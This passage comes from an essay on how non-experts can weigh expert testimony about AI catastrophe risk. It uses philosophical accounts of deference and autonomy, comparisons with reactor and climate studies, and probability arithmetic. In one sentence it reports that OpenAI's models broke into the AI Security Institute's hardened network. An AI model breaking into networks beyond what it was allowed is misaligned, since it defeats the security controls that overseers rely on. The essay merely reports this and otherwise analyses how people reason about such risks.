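Rasmussen's team had to produce a number, which gave its critics something definite to attack and showed regulators where they needed research. Neither AI body has to produce one. This may be wise, since a figure agreed by 100 experts could give a false impression of precision, as the summary of the reactor study did. But nobody is officially responsible for connecting the parts, and a gap between two chapters is easier to overlook when nobody has to multiply their results.

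### Translators and explanations

Millgram proposes employing translators for arguments that cross many fields. He thinks philosophers trained in analysing concepts could help specialists in different disciplines understand one another. On AI, for example, a translator might notice that an engineer and a political scientist mean different things by a "warning" of dangerous behaviour.

Nguyen doubts that understanding is enough. Someone who learns a shoulder exercise from a physical therapist might teach it to friends without knowing that it can worsen a rare nerve condition. A clear explanation can hide this danger by making the learner feel competent. Nguyen wants the philosophers to focus on making sure that whatever passes between fields is clear and stable.

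Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, is more hopeful about explanation. Some experts, such as dentists, can be judged by an obvious test, but climate scientists and epidemiologists study complicated systems in which success may take years to show. Douglas argues that these experts should have to explain their judgments to outsiders, including why they reject the alternatives. They needn't present all their evidence, but people who can't give any such explanation shouldn't count as experts.

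Specialists on AI catastrophe are an extreme case because they can't demonstrate success at all, so Douglas's requirement seems reasonable for them. It would exclude some commentators who have plainly not considered the arguments they dismiss. It would do little to settle disagreements among the rest, since Hinton and LeCun can both explain their views fluently. Douglas also admits that some pseudo-experts talk well, and suggests watching how people respond to criticism and new evidence. That test is slow, but a layperson can apply it by checking, for example, whether a forecaster who was surprised by AI progress admitted it and changed the forecast.

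Douglas also denies that narrow specialisation is inevitable. Universities reward academics for impressing their own discipline, so academics mostly talk to each other. Hiring committees could change this by giving interdisciplinary work equal weight, and more people would then have a reason to study the gaps in the AI question. This is a good long-term answer, though it won't help someone who has to decide what to believe this year.

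### Four ways to deal with the gaps

Someone who has deferred to each field and still faces unanswered questions can suspend judgment, defer to generalist forecasters, defer to a body that reviews the evidence, or judge the gaps alone. These choices allow different kinds of intellectual autonomy, and Nguyen distinguishes three. People have direct autonomy when they understand the reasons for a belief themselves. They have delegational autonomy when they choose, for good reasons, to trust someone whose work they can't follow, and still take responsibility for the whole. They have management autonomy when they leave the inner workings of each field to its specialists but control how the fields' answers fit together. Nguyen compares this to programming, where a game's programmers can use separate software to send its picture to a screen without needing to know how that software works.

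Suspending judgment has the advantage of honesty. When the government studied reactor accidents in 1957, some experts refused to give any probability because a number would have implied that it could be known. The estimates that followed lend some support to their refusal. Someone who suspends judgment on a gap can still use the fields' other answers, which may cap the total risk.

But people have to act, and ignoring a gap usually amounts to choosing a number for it. A climate model without tipping points treats the damage from them as zero. Similarly, a government that spends nothing on a danger because its probability is unknown behaves as if the probability were tiny. *Climate Change Policy* notes that studies that allowed for some of the uncertainty about damage typically found a stronger case for cutting emissions. Uncertainty may not strengthen the case for every measure against AI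 risk, since some would be costly if the danger proved small, but the climate studies show that it isn't automatically a reason to wait.

A person who defers to superforecasters gets a number for the whole question, including the parts no discipline covers, and avoids the temptation to choose convenient experts. Pindyck proposes something similar for climate, except that he would ask specialists. Deferring suits someone who accepts epistemic modesty, because the forecasters have a measured record and the person doesn't. But the forecasters have no field to consult on the uncovered parts either, so the person is delegating independent judgment to people who may be better at it. Their record gives some reason to think they are, but it comes from other kinds of question, and they have often underestimated the speed of AI progress.

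Delegating in this way can also leave a person unable to adjust a belief when conditions change, because someone who accepts it purely on authority has no basis for doing so. Nguyen takes this point from the philosopher Philip Nickel. A reader who had memorised only the biosecurity specialists' figure for the risk of a large epidemic wouldn't have known that a new model had made it obsolete.

Bodies like the two AI panels deal with this better, because they publish their reasons and revise them. They also bring together people whom no private reader could assemble, and their membership rules make it harder for one school of thought to dominate. But they give no verdict on the overall risk for a reader to adopt. The *International AI Safety Report* says that experts disagree widely about loss of control, so by Lewis's rule for divided experts, a modest reader should have little confidence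 in any answer. On the gaps, deferring to the panels therefore leads back to suspended judgment, though a much better informed one. Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition appeared ten months before OpenAI's models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network.

Using one's own judgment only on the gaps comes closest to management autonomy. The person accepts the fields' answers on the parts they have studied, then judges whether those answers mean the same thing in each field and how to answer the remaining questions. This gives the fields the respect called for in the reply, and lets the person update when a field reports something new. It also makes disagreements easier to trace, since two people who accept the same expert answers can disagree only about the gaps.

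The danger is that a few amateur judgments can determine the result. If the fields' answers multiply to 40% and a reasonable person could put the remaining step anywhere between 2% and 80%, the total could be from 0.8% to 32%. Someone might defer to the fields on five questions out of six and still end up believing what they believed before. Levy and Varley's complaint that outsiders lack know-how applies here too.

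One person's biases also affect every gap they assess, whether they are gloomy by temperament or trust institutions too much. If a catastrophe requires five unstudied steps and a person overestimates the probability of each by a fifth, their estimate for the catastrophe will be about two and a half times too high. They could reduce this error by asking different people to judge different gaps, ideally people who disagree about the overall risk, and by writing down their own answers before multiplying.
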